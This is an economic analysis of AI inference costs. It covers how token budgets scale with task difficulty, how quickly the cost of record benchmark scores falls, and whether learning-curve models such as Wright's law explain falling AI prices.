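The exponent b was below 1 for 20 of the 25 systems analysed, including GPT-5.4 (0.64), Claude Opus 4.6 (0.72) and Gemini 3.1 Pro (0.47). A problem that takes people ten times as long therefore takes GPT-5.4 only 4.4 times as many tokens, so the cost ratio falls by more than half. The five systems with b above 1 all put a model inside a more elaborate problem-solving program, and the estimate for one of them came from only four problems.

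These results probably make the curve look flatter than it is. Holmes and Schmitt left out problems that a system solved less than half the time, which are the ones where retries cost most. When they lowered the cutoff to a quarter, GPT-5.4's b rose to 0.75. Human time is also a noisy measure here, which lowers the fitted b. It is the average time of the five fastest solvers, and the website's clock starts when it publishes a problem, even if the solver begins later. If all the scatter in GPT-5.4's data came from human time, b would be about 1.2 instead of 0.64. The data therefore fit a cost ratio that falls with difficulty, stays flat or rises slowly, but not one that rises steeply among problems the model can usually solve.

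In *More compute, more capability*, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports the fewest tokens that any agent needed to solve each of 211 software tasks from METR and 78 of its own hacking exercises. That number rises with the time a human needs, following a power law with an exponent of roughly 0.7 to 1.0, but AISI doesn't specify whether the exponent applies to time or to tokens. If it applies to time, an hour-long task needs 18 to 60 times as many tokens as a one-minute task, and the cost ratio stays flat or falls. If it applies to tokens, the hour-long task needs 60 to 350 times as many, and the ratio stays flat or rises. AISI's illustration of thousands of tokens for a minute's work, millions for an hour's and billions for a week's fits the second reading better.

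Part of the difference between the two studies might come from whether they count the text that agents reread. An agent usually rereads the whole record of its work at each step. If each step adds 1,000 tokens, a 20-step task involves reading about 210,000 tokens and a 200-step task about 20 million, almost 100 times as many for ten times the steps. Holmes and Schmitt counted only the tokens a model writes, whereas AISI's budgets include everything it reads. Providers discount text that a model has recently read, so rereading raises cost much less than it raises the token count. The effect of rereading also levels off on very long tasks, when the agent replaces the early part of its record with a summary.

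### What larger budgets achieve

The run-level data show what agents spent, but not what they could have done with more or less money. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026) varied the budget directly. It tested six models, three from Anthropic and three from OpenAI, on five benchmarks with token limits well above the usual ones. Agents could submit up to 999 answers and could summarise their earlier work to make room for more. In half the runs, they learned whether each answer was right.

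| Benchmark | Usual limit (tokens) | Raised limit (tokens) | Average gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repairs) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
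| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The HealthBench gain is measured in that test's own points. The software gains are small partly because evaluators already allow large budgets for those tests. AISI found that success on the two software benchmarks was about 25% higher with a limit of 10 million tokens than with 1 million. The FrontierMath result is uncertain because McFadyen and colleagues used only 12 of its problems and the gain differed greatly between models.

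Gains like these can take far more tokens per solution. Suppose a model solves 40 of 100 problems within a million tokens each, and 12 more when the limit is 10 million. Counting failed attempts, the first 40 solutions take at most 2.5 million tokens each. The higher limit adds 9 million tokens for each of the 48 problems the model still doesn't solve, and perhaps 4 million for each of the 12 it does. That adds 480 million tokens, or 40 million per extra solution, at least 16 times as many as for each of the first 40.

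Cost rises steeply with difficulty here, mostly because of failures on problems the model never solves. A buyer who could tell early which problems are hopeless would avoid much of the expense. Feedback matters for a similar reason. On Humanity's Last Exam, the larger budget added 15.5 points when the agent learned whether its answers were right and 8.3 when it didn't. Both results count an attempt as a success if any of its answers was right, but a real user would still have to pick out the right one.

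McFadyen and colleagues also compared successive generations of models. On all six benchmarks in this analysis, which included a set of hacking exercises, newer models solved more tasks. They were more reliable on five and used significantly fewer tokens on only four. Newer models therefore expanded the range of solvable tasks more consistently than they reduced the tokens used per task, which suggests that lower token prices account for much of the fall in the cost of a given task.

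In AISI's experiments on hacking exercises, the time horizon depended on the token budget. With 2.5 million tokens per task, the best models had an 80% time horizon (the length of task they complete four times in five) of about two hours. With 50 million, it was about 14 hours. The token limit rose 20-fold and the horizon sevenfold, so the token limit per hour of human work nearly tripled. As in Ord's analysis, the limit is a ceiling, and actual use may be lower. At $1 per million tokens, about the average input price on OpenRouter in 2025, 50 million tokens cost $50. A person at $120 an hour would cost $1,680 for 14 hours, about 34 times as much.

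The fitted trend in AISI's horizons was also about 60% steeper at the larger token limit, whereas the affordable horizon in METR's data grew equally fast under every cap. The results differ because AISI's limit is a fixed number of tokens, which becomes tighter relative to human pay as tasks get longer. The caps on METR's data were fractions of the human cost, so they grew with the task.

On everyday tasks, higher effort adds little cost in absolute terms. *ShellBench* (2026) tested 19 models as agents, and 18 of them did better at the highest effort setting than at the lowest. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded on 58.8% of attempts at $0.56 each, averaged over three effort settings, and on 66.4% at $0.77 each at the highest setting. If attempts are independent, the cost per completed task rises from $0.95 to $1.16. Each additional success costs about $2.76, which is nearly three times the $0.95 average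 but less than the cost of two minutes of a $120-an-hour engineer's time.

### Open-ended work

Time horizons suit tasks that are either completed or not. For open-ended work, such as making a program run faster, where further improvement is always possible, METR measures cost directly with an "expenditure horizon". The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes this as the budget at which an AI agent and a person achieve the same improvement. The agent achieves more than the person on smaller budgets and less on larger ones.

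METR measured expenditure horizons on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. From interviews with two leading contributors and an AI model's estimates, it estimated that each 1% gain in speed takes about 16 hours of human work, or $2,500. The AI agents started from an already highly optimised record, and METR let each run spend up to $10,000. GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%, while GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 made no gains that held up when checked. The agents' expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300.

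This is the clearest case of an agent's costs rising more steeply with difficulty than a person's. The agents found a few cheap improvements and then little more, while people had kept finding improvements over about $250,000 worth of work. But the cost of the human work is very uncertain, and METR tested each agent without a person to guide it.

More recent models do better on some research tasks. *TasteVal* (2026), which compares AI systems with human experts on experimental research, counts the cost of AI use, computing ($2.50 per chip-hour) and researchers' time ($119 an hour). On four of its tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 did better than the human experts at lower cost throughout the range of budgets tested. The two were not equal at any budget, so *TasteVal* couldn't calculate an expenditure horizon. These tasks differ from the speedrun, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the change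 comes from the newer model.

### Recent costs of expert work

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra et al., 2026) tested GPT-6 Astra on 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics. The model got 49 of the final answers right, at an average cost of less than $3 each. A world expert would typically need up to about a day for each calculation. At the average US physicist's pay of about $82 an hour, an eight-hour day costs $658, so for a calculation that takes a full day, the model costs less than 0.5% as much as the physicist. That is lower than the 3% for METR's software tasks, even though the physics requires much rarer expertise.

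Longer cybersecurity tasks cost more. AISI reported in December 2026 that GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost on AISI's hardest simulated company network was $168, about 84 minutes of an engineer's pay at $120 an hour. A human expert would need roughly 20 hours for an earlier AISI test network. If the hardest network would take a person at least that long, the human cost at the same rate would be at least $2,400, and the model's cost would be at most 7% of that.

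## What a first success costs and when it becomes affordable

AI agents are cheap compared with people on tasks where the agents already succeed about half the time. But the first system to reach a new level of performance can cost far more than a person, and most potential users have to wait for the price to fall.

### The rising cost of record scores

Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the best-scoring model available on GPQA Diamond, AIME and SWE-bench Verified rose 3- to 18-fold a year between April 2024 and November 2025. Over the same period, the cost of reaching a fixed score fell five- to tenfold a year. At those rates, if this year's record costs $100, matching it next year will cost $10 to $20, and next year's record will cost $300 to $1,800.

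They also estimated how much of the improvement in scores went with higher spending, by fitting two equations to each benchmark:

ln(Y/(1−Y)) = α + b × t

ln(Y/(1−Y)) = α + b′ × t + p × log(cost of running the benchmark)

Y is a model's score and t is the date in years. The first equation measures how fast scores rose (b), and the second how fast they rose among models that cost the same to run (b′). These are the results for the best-value models:

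| Benchmark | Prices in the sample | Yearly gain (b) | Yearly gain at constant cost (b′) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 53 | 1.30 | 0.68 | 48% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 13 | 1.10 | 0.89 | 19% |
| AIME | 42 | 2.60 | 2.20 | 15% |

A yearly gain of 1.30 takes a model from 50% to 79%, while a gain of 0.68 takes it only to 66%. About half of the progress on GPQA Diamond was therefore associated with higher spending, compared with less than a fifth on software repair and mathematics. The software figure is uncertain because the difference between 1.10 and 0.89 is smaller than either number's standard error.

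Results under spending limits are similar. On GPQA Diamond, the best score within a fixed budget levelled off. On AIME, models that cost $0.10 to run took about three months to match the earlier scores of $1.00 models. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that mathematics and programming gained more from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. This training doesn't directly make the model more expensive to run.

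Only seven of these models set records on GPQA Diamond, and five did on each of the other two benchmarks. The 3- to 18-fold range depends on these few models. Among the seven, scores rose by 1.00 a year whether or not the equation included cost. Among the five on AIME, the gain went up from 2.5 to 3.3 when the equation held cost constant, which would mean that more expensive models did worse. Five data points are too few to support that conclusion or a precise growth rate for record costs. The finding that half of GPQA progress was associated with spending is better supported, but it describes the best-value models, not the record-setters.

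### What o3's ARC-AGI score costs now

The best-known expensive record is on ARC-AGI-1, a set of coloured-grid puzzles in which the solver must work out a rule from a few examples. Most people find them easy, but GPT-4o scored only 5% in 2024. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that a preview of OpenAI's o3 scored 87.5% that December. For each puzzle, the system generated 1,024 samples totalling about 57 million tokens.

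Gundlach and colleagues put the cost at about $3,000 a task. ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the test, has since revised its own estimate to $4,560. Because the preview was never on sale, ARC Prize now bases its estimate on the price of a later OpenAI model, o3-pro, which is $80 per million tokens. ARC Prize had paid people about $5 a task.

A run with six samples per puzzle scored 75.7% and cost $26 per puzzle. The larger run cost about $453,000 more across the 100 test puzzles and solved about 12 more, or roughly $38,000 for each additional puzzle solved.

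By the end of July 2026, a better score cost $0.02 a task. ARC Prize's *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731* (2026) reports that the model scored 89.0% on the same semi-private test set. The price of matching o3 had fallen about 228,000-fold in just over 19 months, or about 2,000-fold a year. (ARC Prize rounds to the cent, so the true fall could be between 180,000-fold and 300,000-fold.) Compared with o3's cheaper run, the price had fallen about 1,300-fold, or 86-fold a year, and the score was much higher.

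Much of the drop in cost came from no longer needing repeated samples. Each of o3's samples used about 56,000 tokens and cost about $4.50. A model that got the same score from one sample, at the same price and length, would have reduced the cost a thousandfold. If DeepSeek's model does answer in one pass, the remaining reduction of about 220-fold came from cheaper and fewer tokens.

DeepSeek's model has cheap tokens partly because it uses only 13 billion of its 284 billion parameters at a time. It has the same design and price as the previous version, but its score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index rose from 40 to about 50 (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

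The two-cent figure probably overstates how cheap o3's general ability has become. In its review of the 2025 competition, ARC Prize (2025) concluded that developers' models were overfitting to ARC-AGI-1 and its successor, ARC-AGI-2, although it couldn't tell whether developers intended this or how much it helped. One clue was that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think used the puzzles' standard colour codes when nothing in its instructions mentioned colours. (OpenAI had also trained the o3 preview on 75% of the public training puzzles, so the starting point had some tuning in it too.)

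Scores on the newest test, ARC-AGI-3, support this doubt. The test consists of unfamiliar games whose rules the player has to discover. ARC Prize's *Results* lists DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a later model in the same series, at 94.5% on ARC-AGI-1 but at most 5.8% on ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI's GPT-6 scored 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3.

The cost of solving ARC-AGI-2 tasks followed a similar path. At the end of 2025 the company Poetiq built a program around Gemini 3 Pro that repeatedly revised the model's answers. It raised the score from 31% to 54% and the cost from $0.81 to $31 a task, 38 times as much. About eight months later DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731 scored 61.4% at $0.04 a task.

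Costs are already high again on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the 99.9% run cost $18,817 for the whole set of games. ARC Prize paid its human players about $13 for each game they attempted and $5 more for each one they finished, so the same money would have paid for more than a thousand finished games. It had planned to build only "hundreds" of games for the whole benchmark, so human players were probably cheaper than the model.

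On ARC-AGI-3, however, higher scores sometimes cost less. With ARC Prize's own simple software, which let the model keep only its written notes between moves, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% for $26,098 at the highest effort. With no reasoning, it scored 35.2% but cost $49,791, probably because a player who doesn't understand a game wastes more moves. When ARC Prize switched to software that preserved the model's earlier reasoning, the highest-effort run scored 98.6% for $17,332, about a third less than with the simple software.

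### Whether longer reasoning stays expensive

Ord and Jean-Stanislas Denain, a researcher at Epoch AI, disagree about how much the high cost of a first success matters. In his essay summaries in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*, Ord says that most recent gains in reasoning come from using much more computation each time a model runs. A developer can't spread that cost over more users, as it can with the cost of training.

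Ord also argues that more reinforcement learning is a poor substitute for more inference. He bases this on a chart that OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model. As inference rose a hundredfold, o1's AIME score rose from about 20% to about 80%. As reinforcement learning rose a hundredfold, the score rose from about 33% to 66%. The second slope is roughly half as steep, so matching the gain from a hundredfold increase in inference would take about 10,000 (100 × 100) times as much reinforcement learning. He thinks reinforcement learning mostly helps by teaching a model to make good use of longer outputs, and customers have to pay for the extra length. He expects the growing use of inference to limit how many people a developer can serve and how many can afford the service, and he expects developers to turn back partly to pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of text.

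In Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), Denain accepts much of Ord's argument. He agrees that harder tasks often need more steps, and that when a model can solve a task by computing for longer, this is often more efficient than training it further. But he argues that the burden doesn't last. Ord looked at models that were at the frontier when they came out, which shows what a new capability costs at first but not a year or two later.

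Denain's main example is FrontierMath. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini at its high reasoning setting needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27%. In December 2025, GPT-5.2 reached the same score at its low setting with about 5 million. GPT-5.2 used about a ninth of the tokens, but each one cost nearly three times as much, so the total cost fell about threefold. That is equivalent to about a fivefold fall per year, at the low end of the 5- to 10-fold range that Denain considers typical.

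The threefold fall comes from one pair of models and may not hold for the cheapest way of reaching each score. In the later Epoch AI data that TechSpot described, FrontierMath costs changed little until mid-2026. But the example shows that long reasoning can get cheaper even when token prices rise, because a stronger model can reach the same answer in fewer steps.

Denain also questions the 10,000-fold estimate. OpenAI removed the numbers from the horizontal axes of its chart, and Ord had to read the slopes off a few points. A different training method can also change the slope a lot. In one study Denain cites, a newer method raised scores more than twice as much as an older one for the same increase in training, although at a much smaller scale than o1's. He suspects that OpenAI had little reason to make reinforcement learning efficient when it was still a small part of the training cost.

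The evidence on the price of a fixed level of performance strongly favours Denain. In nearly every series that follows the cheapest adequate model, the price falls several-fold a year, and ARC-AGI-1 is an extreme case. The results of Gundlach and colleagues also fit his view of reinforcement learning better than Ord's, since progress was least associated with spending in mathematics and programming, where they think reinforcement learning helped most.

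Ord's point still applies to anyone who has to have the best model. A law firm whose opponents all use the newest system can't save money by using last year's. Upgrading to each new model can also raise a customer's bill even when token prices stay the same. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash scored three points higher than Gemini 3.7 Flash on the Intelligence Index and had the same token prices, but cost about 40% more per task because it wrote 30% more and took more turns on agent tests.

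### The waiting time

For a buyer whose needs stay fixed, the wait depends on two numbers. Suppose the first success costs C₀ and the buyer will pay at most W, which might be what a person would charge for the same work. R = C₀/W is the number of times too expensive the first success is. If the cost falls d-fold each year, it is C₀/d^t after t years. The buyer can afford it when this equals W, which happens when d^t = R. Taking logarithms gives

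t = ln R / ln d

The table shows the wait in years for a task that is 10, 100 or 1,000 times too expensive at first.

| Yearly fall in cost | R = 10 | R = 100 | R = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13-fold | 0.9 | 1.8 | 2.7 |
| 5-fold | 1.4 | 2.9 | 4.3 |
| 3-fold | 2.1 | 4.2 | 6.3 |
| 40% (1.7-fold) | 4.5 | 9.0 | 13.5 |

The 13-fold and 5-fold rates apply to a buyer who always switches to the cheapest adequate model, while the 40% rate may apply to a company that rarely changes supplier.

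Gundlach and colleagues attribute the threefold rate to better algorithms alone. They start from open-weight models, where shrinking profit margins have little effect, and then remove the 30% yearly fall in the cost per unit of chip performance. The threefold rate is a reasonable guess for a period when chips stop getting cheaper and sellers have no margins left to cut.

The wait depends on the logarithm of R, so a mistake about the first price changes it less than one might expect. Each tenfold increase in R adds 0.9 years if prices fall 13-fold a year and 1.4 years if they fall fivefold. Denain's example is an AI that can rebuild the web interface of a complicated economic model for $50,000. At his fastest rate, tenfold a year, the price would be $5,000 after one year and $500 after two. At fivefold a year, it would be $10,000 after one year and $2,000 after two, and a buyer with $500 to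 spend would wait about 2.9 years.

The formula also gives the delay between buyers with different budgets. If one hospital would pay $1,000 for an analysis and another only $10, the second has to wait 1.8 years longer at the 13-fold rate and 2.9 years longer at the 5-fold rate.

When the first success already costs less than paying a person to do the task, R is below 1 and there is no wait. This is usually true of the software agents METR tests, which probably cost 3% to 10% as much as a person on tasks near their time horizon. The wait matters mostly for records that developers set by running a model many times, as OpenAI did with o3.

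o3 cost $4,560 per task on ARC-AGI-1, and ARC Prize paid people $5, so R was about 912. If prices fall 13-fold a year, the formula predicts a wait of 2.7 years. The actual wait was at most 19 months, and about 11 months if the price fell steadily. ARC-AGI-1 was a famous test that many developers were trying to beat, so the price of an ordinary task is likely to fall more slowly.

### When the formula fails

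Costs fall fastest when a level of performance is new, so assuming a constant rate d overstates short waits and understates very long ones. If the rate slows smoothly over two years from Roodman and Bye's 66% a quarter to their 32%, and then stays there, the wait is about seven months instead of eleven for R = 10, about 1.4 years instead of 1.8 for R = 100, and 4.2 years instead of 3.6 for R = 10,000.

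Costs may also stop falling before they reach W. Denain thinks models below some size probably can't be good general agents, however well developers train them. He adds that heavily distilled models (small ones trained to imitate a larger model) seem more brittle, and that benchmarks may overstate how good they are. If so, a buyer who needs reliability will wait longer than one who needs only the benchmark score.

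The cost of checking the work can lengthen the wait too. Suppose a first success costs $5,000 and a person would charge $100. R is 50, and at the 5-fold rate the wait is 2.4 years. If checking each result costs $80, the AI has to cost no more than $20, so R rises to 250 and the wait to 3.4 years.

The human price can change too. If AI competition pushes it down by 20% a year, an AI cost that falls threefold a year falls only 2.4-fold relative to it, and the wait for R = 100 grows from 4.2 years to 5.3. The wait could be shorter for long tasks if they are worth more per hour, because buyers would pay for them sooner. A reader in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* doubted that a task twice as long is worth exactly twice as much, as a constant hourly wage implies, and asked whether anyone had evidence on how the value of models changes with their capabilities.

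If the buyer also wants a task that takes g times as much computation each year, the wait becomes ln R / ln(d/g). With d at 3 and g at 2, the wait for R = 100 is over 11 years. If g is at least d, the wait never ends. A buyer who always wants the record score is in this position, since the cost of reaching it has been rising.

The formula also assumes that the price follows the cost of computing, which is not true when chips are scarce. Suppose the available chips can do one million tasks a year, and buyers would pay $100 or more per task for 50 million tasks a year. Sellers can charge well over $100 even if each task costs them $1, because only the highest bidders get served. The price falls to $100 when capacity reaches 50 million tasks a year. If better software and new chips together raise capacity tenfold a year, this takes 1.7 years. If demand at $100 also doubles every year, capacity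 grows only fivefold a year relative to demand, and the wait is 2.4 years. A lower cost per task helps here only because it lets the same chips do more tasks.

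## What learning curves say about scale

The formula for the waiting time takes the yearly fall in cost as given, but whether that fall continues depends on its cause. If costs fall because people use more AI each year, they should fall more slowly once growth in use slows, but if research drives them down, they could keep falling even when sales are flat.

### Hardware, algorithms and competition

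Gundlach and colleagues split the fall in cost among better chips, better algorithms and stronger competition. They attribute the fall in open-weight prices to chips and algorithms, because competition already keeps those prices close to cost. They then divide that fall by the yearly fall in the cost of chip performance to get the contribution of algorithms. The effect of competition is the extra fall when closed models are included, since their developers have larger profit margins to lose.

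These are the factors by which a given score became cheaper each year among best-value models:

| | GPQA Diamond | AIME |
|---|---|---|
| All models | 5.3 | 11.7 |
| Open-weight models | 4.6 | 4.7 |
| Chips | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Algorithms (90% interval) | 3.2 (1.5 to 6.8) | 3.3 (1.4 to 7.9) |
| Competition | 1.2 | 2.5 |

The last three rows multiply to the first, apart from rounding. "Algorithms" covers every technical gain that doesn't come from chips, including better training data and methods for making models smaller. The competition factor may include more than profit margins. For example, if closed developers had better unpublished techniques for mathematics, the 2.5 for AIME would include their effect.

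The threefold figure describes only the best-value open-weight models. Among all open-weight models, the cost of a given GPQA score fell more slowly than the cost of chips, so the factor for algorithms was 0.85 (interval 0.43 to 1.7). Many new models answered these questions no more efficiently than older ones.

The chip factor is also uncertain. Gundlach's team took it from an earlier Epoch AI analysis, whose title gives the improvement in performance per dollar as around 30% each year. The team treated this as a 30% fall in cost, which is a factor of 1.43, but 30% more performance per dollar is a factor of 1.3. Using 1.3 would raise the contribution of algorithms on GPQA Diamond from 3.2 to about 3.5. In a newer Epoch AI estimate, the average dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49% more performance each year since 2023 (interval 36% to 66%), which would lower the contribution to about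 3.1.

Hardware performance per dollar barely rose until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as Nvidia's Blackwell generation took over most new spending. Chips bought in 2025 delivered 91% more performance per dollar than those bought in 2024. Gundlach's data run from April 2024 to November 2025, so they cover this period of rapid gains. If the firms hosting open-weight models had run entirely on new chips, algorithms would account for a factor of only about 2.4. But hosts also keep older chips running, so the right figure is probably between 2.4 and 3.2.

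All of these chip figures rest on peak arithmetic speed, which is a poor measure of how much work a chip does when running a trained model. Li's November 2026 analysis for Epoch AI, *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, estimates that the amount of agent work the world's AI chips could do grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Each unit of raw computation therefore supported about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier. Epoch AI's measure also accounts for memory and the links between chips. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) note in *The Epoch Brief* that inference can improve much more than raw speed suggests.

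If the same thing happened in 2024 and 2025, Gundlach's method credited algorithms with some gains that came from hardware. Multiplying 1.43 by 1.8 gives a hardware factor of about 2.5 and lowers the algorithmic factor to 1.8. The calculation is rough because the two estimates cover different years and Li's is for agent work instead of exam questions.

Gundlach and colleagues support their estimate of a threefold gain a year with a study that found better models improved energy efficiency 3.1-fold between 2023 and 2025, with hardware held constant. But that gain took about two years, which works out to about 1.8-fold a year. Tadepalli (2026) notes in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* that published estimates of efficiency progress differ by a factor of ten. Threefold a year is a fair central guess, but twofold would fit the evidence about as well.

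### How developers cut the cost of serving a model

Developers use several techniques to make each answer cheaper, and some save money overall only at high volume. One is distillation, which means training a small model to imitate a larger one. The small model needs less arithmetic per token, but training it adds a cost. In Erdil's figures, the small version of Llama 3 cost 70 cents less per million tokens than the large one. If distillation cost $1 million and saved 70 cents per million tokens, it would pay for itself after about 1.4 trillion tokens.

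Zhang and colleagues report that OpenRouter, a marketplace that resells access to models, handled 12 billion tokens a week in February 2024 and 164 trillion a week in October 2026. If the small model handled all of OpenRouter's traffic, it would need more than two years to pay for itself at the earlier volume and an hour and a half at the later one. Developers typically stop serving a version after 16 months, so two years is too long. Large developers had far more traffic than OpenRouter in 2024, so distillation paid off sooner for them, but the example shows why it suits popular uses best.

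Another technique is the mixture-of-experts model, which divides its parameters into groups called experts and uses only a few experts for each token. DeepSeek V4 Flash uses 13 billion of its 284 billion parameters at a time, so it does about 1/22 of the arithmetic of an ordinary "dense" model of the same size.

The saving in arithmetic is only useful if the batches are large. Different requests call on different experts, so a chip serving many requests has to read almost the whole model from memory at each step. If P is the total number of parameters and Pₐ the number active per token, Erdil's formula becomes

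chip-seconds per token = the larger of (P × s)/(b × M) and 2Pₐ/A

The two terms are equal when b = (P/Pₐ) × (s × A)/(2 × M). For the illustrative chip described earlier, a dense model reaches its lowest cost at about 330 requests per batch. A model with DeepSeek's proportions needs 22 times as many, or about 7,300. At 330 requests, the DeepSeek-like model costs as much per token as a dense model of the same total size, and it becomes cheaper only with larger batches.

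Gundlach and colleagues see a similar pattern in prices. Among open-weight models in November 2025, dense models were the best value at the lowest GPQA scores and mixture-of-experts models at higher ones. They suggest that each expert must exceed some minimum size to be useful, and that routing requests among experts makes small-scale use inefficient. The mixture-of-experts models were also newer, so part of their advantage may come from other improvements.

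Small batches leave most of a chip's arithmetic capacity unused. According to Wing's *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win*, published by an investment firm, a chip built to do two or three hundred operations for each byte it loads does only one or two when serving small batches.

OpenRouter's traffic suggests when batches become large enough to avoid this waste. Twelve billion tokens a week is about 20,000 a second. If each user receives 50 tokens a second, that is about 400 requests at once, spread over every model on the marketplace. At 164 trillion tokens a week, the same calculation gives 5.4 million. This is an overestimate because most tokens are input, which models process much faster than output. But even a tenth of that number would fill more than 70 of the large batches that a mixture-of-experts model needs. Popular models probably reached the point some time ago where more volume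 no longer makes batching cheaper. Less popular ones may not have, since the ten largest versions take 88% of OpenRouter's paid revenue in a typical week.

Volume also makes it easier to keep chips busy. If a service averages 100 requests at a time and they arrive independently, the number typically varies by about 10 either way, so covering three times that variation takes 30% spare capacity. With 10,000 requests, the same margin is 3%. Large services can't smooth out the difference between day and night this way, because users in a region sleep at about the same time.

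Better software helps at any volume. *InferenceMAX* (Chen, Patel and Nishball, 2025) describes new chips as bringing a jump in performance each year, while the software that runs models improves continuously. Several of the main programs are free, so small hosts get these improvements too.

More demand can raise prices. Sevilla (2026) finds in *Is a compute crunch coming?* that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply them. Epoch AI expects this to make the best models more expensive to use, and expects everyday users to move to smaller models that will soon match today's best.

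### Wright's law

Economists have a standard way to describe how costs fall with cumulative output. The aeronautical engineer Theodore Wright introduced it in *Factors Affecting the Cost of Airplanes* (1936), where he found that the labour needed to build an aeroplane fell by about 20% each time total output doubled. The general form, known as Wright's law, is

cost = a × x^(−b)

Here x is cumulative output, a is the cost of the first unit, and b determines how fast the cost falls. Doubling x multiplies the cost by 2^(−b), so the learning rate is 1 − 2^(−b). Wright's 20% learning rate corresponds to a b of 0.32. If the first aeroplane takes 100,000 hours of labour, the second takes 80,000, the fourth 64,000 and the 1,024th about 10,700. To double its cumulative output, a factory must build as many aeroplanes as it has already built, so costs fall quickly for a new product and slowly for an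 old one.

The price of a given AI model hardly changes after launch, and savings come with the next model, whereas a factory gets better at building the same design. Zhang and colleagues find that a leading version's share of revenue halves within about twelve weeks. If AI has a learning curve, its horizontal axis should therefore be the output of a whole developer or the whole industry, and experience has to carry over from one model to the next.

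The main alternative to Wright's law is named after Gordon Moore, who observed in 1965 that the number of components on a computer chip was doubling every year. In its general form, Moore's law holds that costs fall at a constant rate over time, whatever the volume:

cost = a × e^(−mt)

In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues tested six formulas for forecasting costs, including Wright's law and Moore's law. They collected cost and output data for 62 technologies, from chemicals to computer hardware, and used the data up to a past date to forecast later costs. Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. The two performed similarly because output tended to grow exponentially.

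In *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2018), Lafond, Bailey and colleagues estimated how wrong experience-curve forecasts are likely to be, and tested their method on 51 products and technologies. The method treats each year's change in cost as a steady effect of experience plus a random shock, so the range of likely costs widens with time, and faster when there are few years of data. AI prices have only a few years of good data. Gundlach's interval for GPQA Diamond, a yearly price fall of 2.4- to 11.5-fold, would compound over five years to a total fall of about 80- to 200,000-fold.

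### Why output and time are hard to tell apart

Suppose cumulative output grows exponentially at rate g, so that x = e^(gt). Putting this into Wright's law gives

cost = a × e^(−bgt)

This is Moore's law with m equal to b × g. A researcher who sees only the falling cost cannot tell which law produced it. If both laws apply, the cost falls at the rate b × g + m, and the researcher can measure only the sum.

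OpenRouter shows how much this matters. Its tokens grew about 35-fold a year, and Zhang and colleagues estimate that quality-adjusted prices fell 71% a year. Each of these explanations fits both figures equally well, but they give different forecasts for a year in which cumulative output only doubles:

| Explanation | Fall if output grows 35-fold | Fall if output doubles |
|---|---|---|
| 21% learning rate, no separate trend | 71% | 21% |
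| 10% learning rate, and prices halve every year anyway | 71% | 55% |
| No learning, only a trend over time | 71% | 71% |

Output can't grow 35-fold a year for long, so the choice between these explanations may matter a great deal for prices in the 2030s.

Research effort grows alongside output, so it may also explain some of the fall in cost. In Tadepalli's model of AI research, algorithms become more efficient as researchers do more work, and each improvement is harder to find than the last. His central estimate implies that doubling cumulative research effort cuts the computation a task needs by about 52% (95% interval 27% to 83%). This is a learning curve with research in place of output. In this model, costs can keep falling when sales are flat, as long as research continues, and AI systems may do a growing share of that research. Tadepalli's estimate is close to the point at which progress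 would accelerate without extra chips or people. The rate of efficiency progress accounts for 45% of his uncertainty about whether that would happen.

### What a jump in output can reveal

Researchers can separate these explanations when output changes for a reason unrelated to cost. The best-known case is the Second World War, when the US government ordered aircraft and ships in quantities that depended on the war, not on their cost. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer studied this case in *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (2022) and found that both growing experience and a separate trend over time lowered the cost of military goods, so neither law fully explained the decline on its own.

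AI chips went through something similar in 2023, when the success of ChatGPT sent companies looking for as many as they could buy. Multiplying Epoch AI's figures for spending by its figures for performance per dollar gives the amount of computing power sold each quarter:

| Period | Growth in quarterly computing power sold | Gain in performance per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2023 to mid-2024 | 7.6-fold | 6% |
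| Mid-2024 to late 2025 | 5.3-fold | 140% |

Cumulative output of AI chips almost certainly more than doubled in the first period, though it grew by less than 7.6-fold because chipmakers had already sold many before 2023. At Wright's learning rate of 20% per doubling, cost should have fallen by at least 20%, but performance per dollar rose only 6%. The large gain came later, with the Blackwell chips.

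This is evidence against the idea that chips quickly get cheaper as more are made, but it isn't conclusive. Nvidia could charge high prices during the shortage, so its costs may have fallen while its prices did not. Epoch AI also uses a single price for most chips throughout their lives, which hides any savings on a chip already in production. An exception is Nvidia's H100, the main chip of the boom, which it prices at $30,000 in 2023 and $26,000 in 2025. Sales in 2023 may also have funded the chip designs of 2025, in which case output did lower costs, but through research and with a delay of a year or two.

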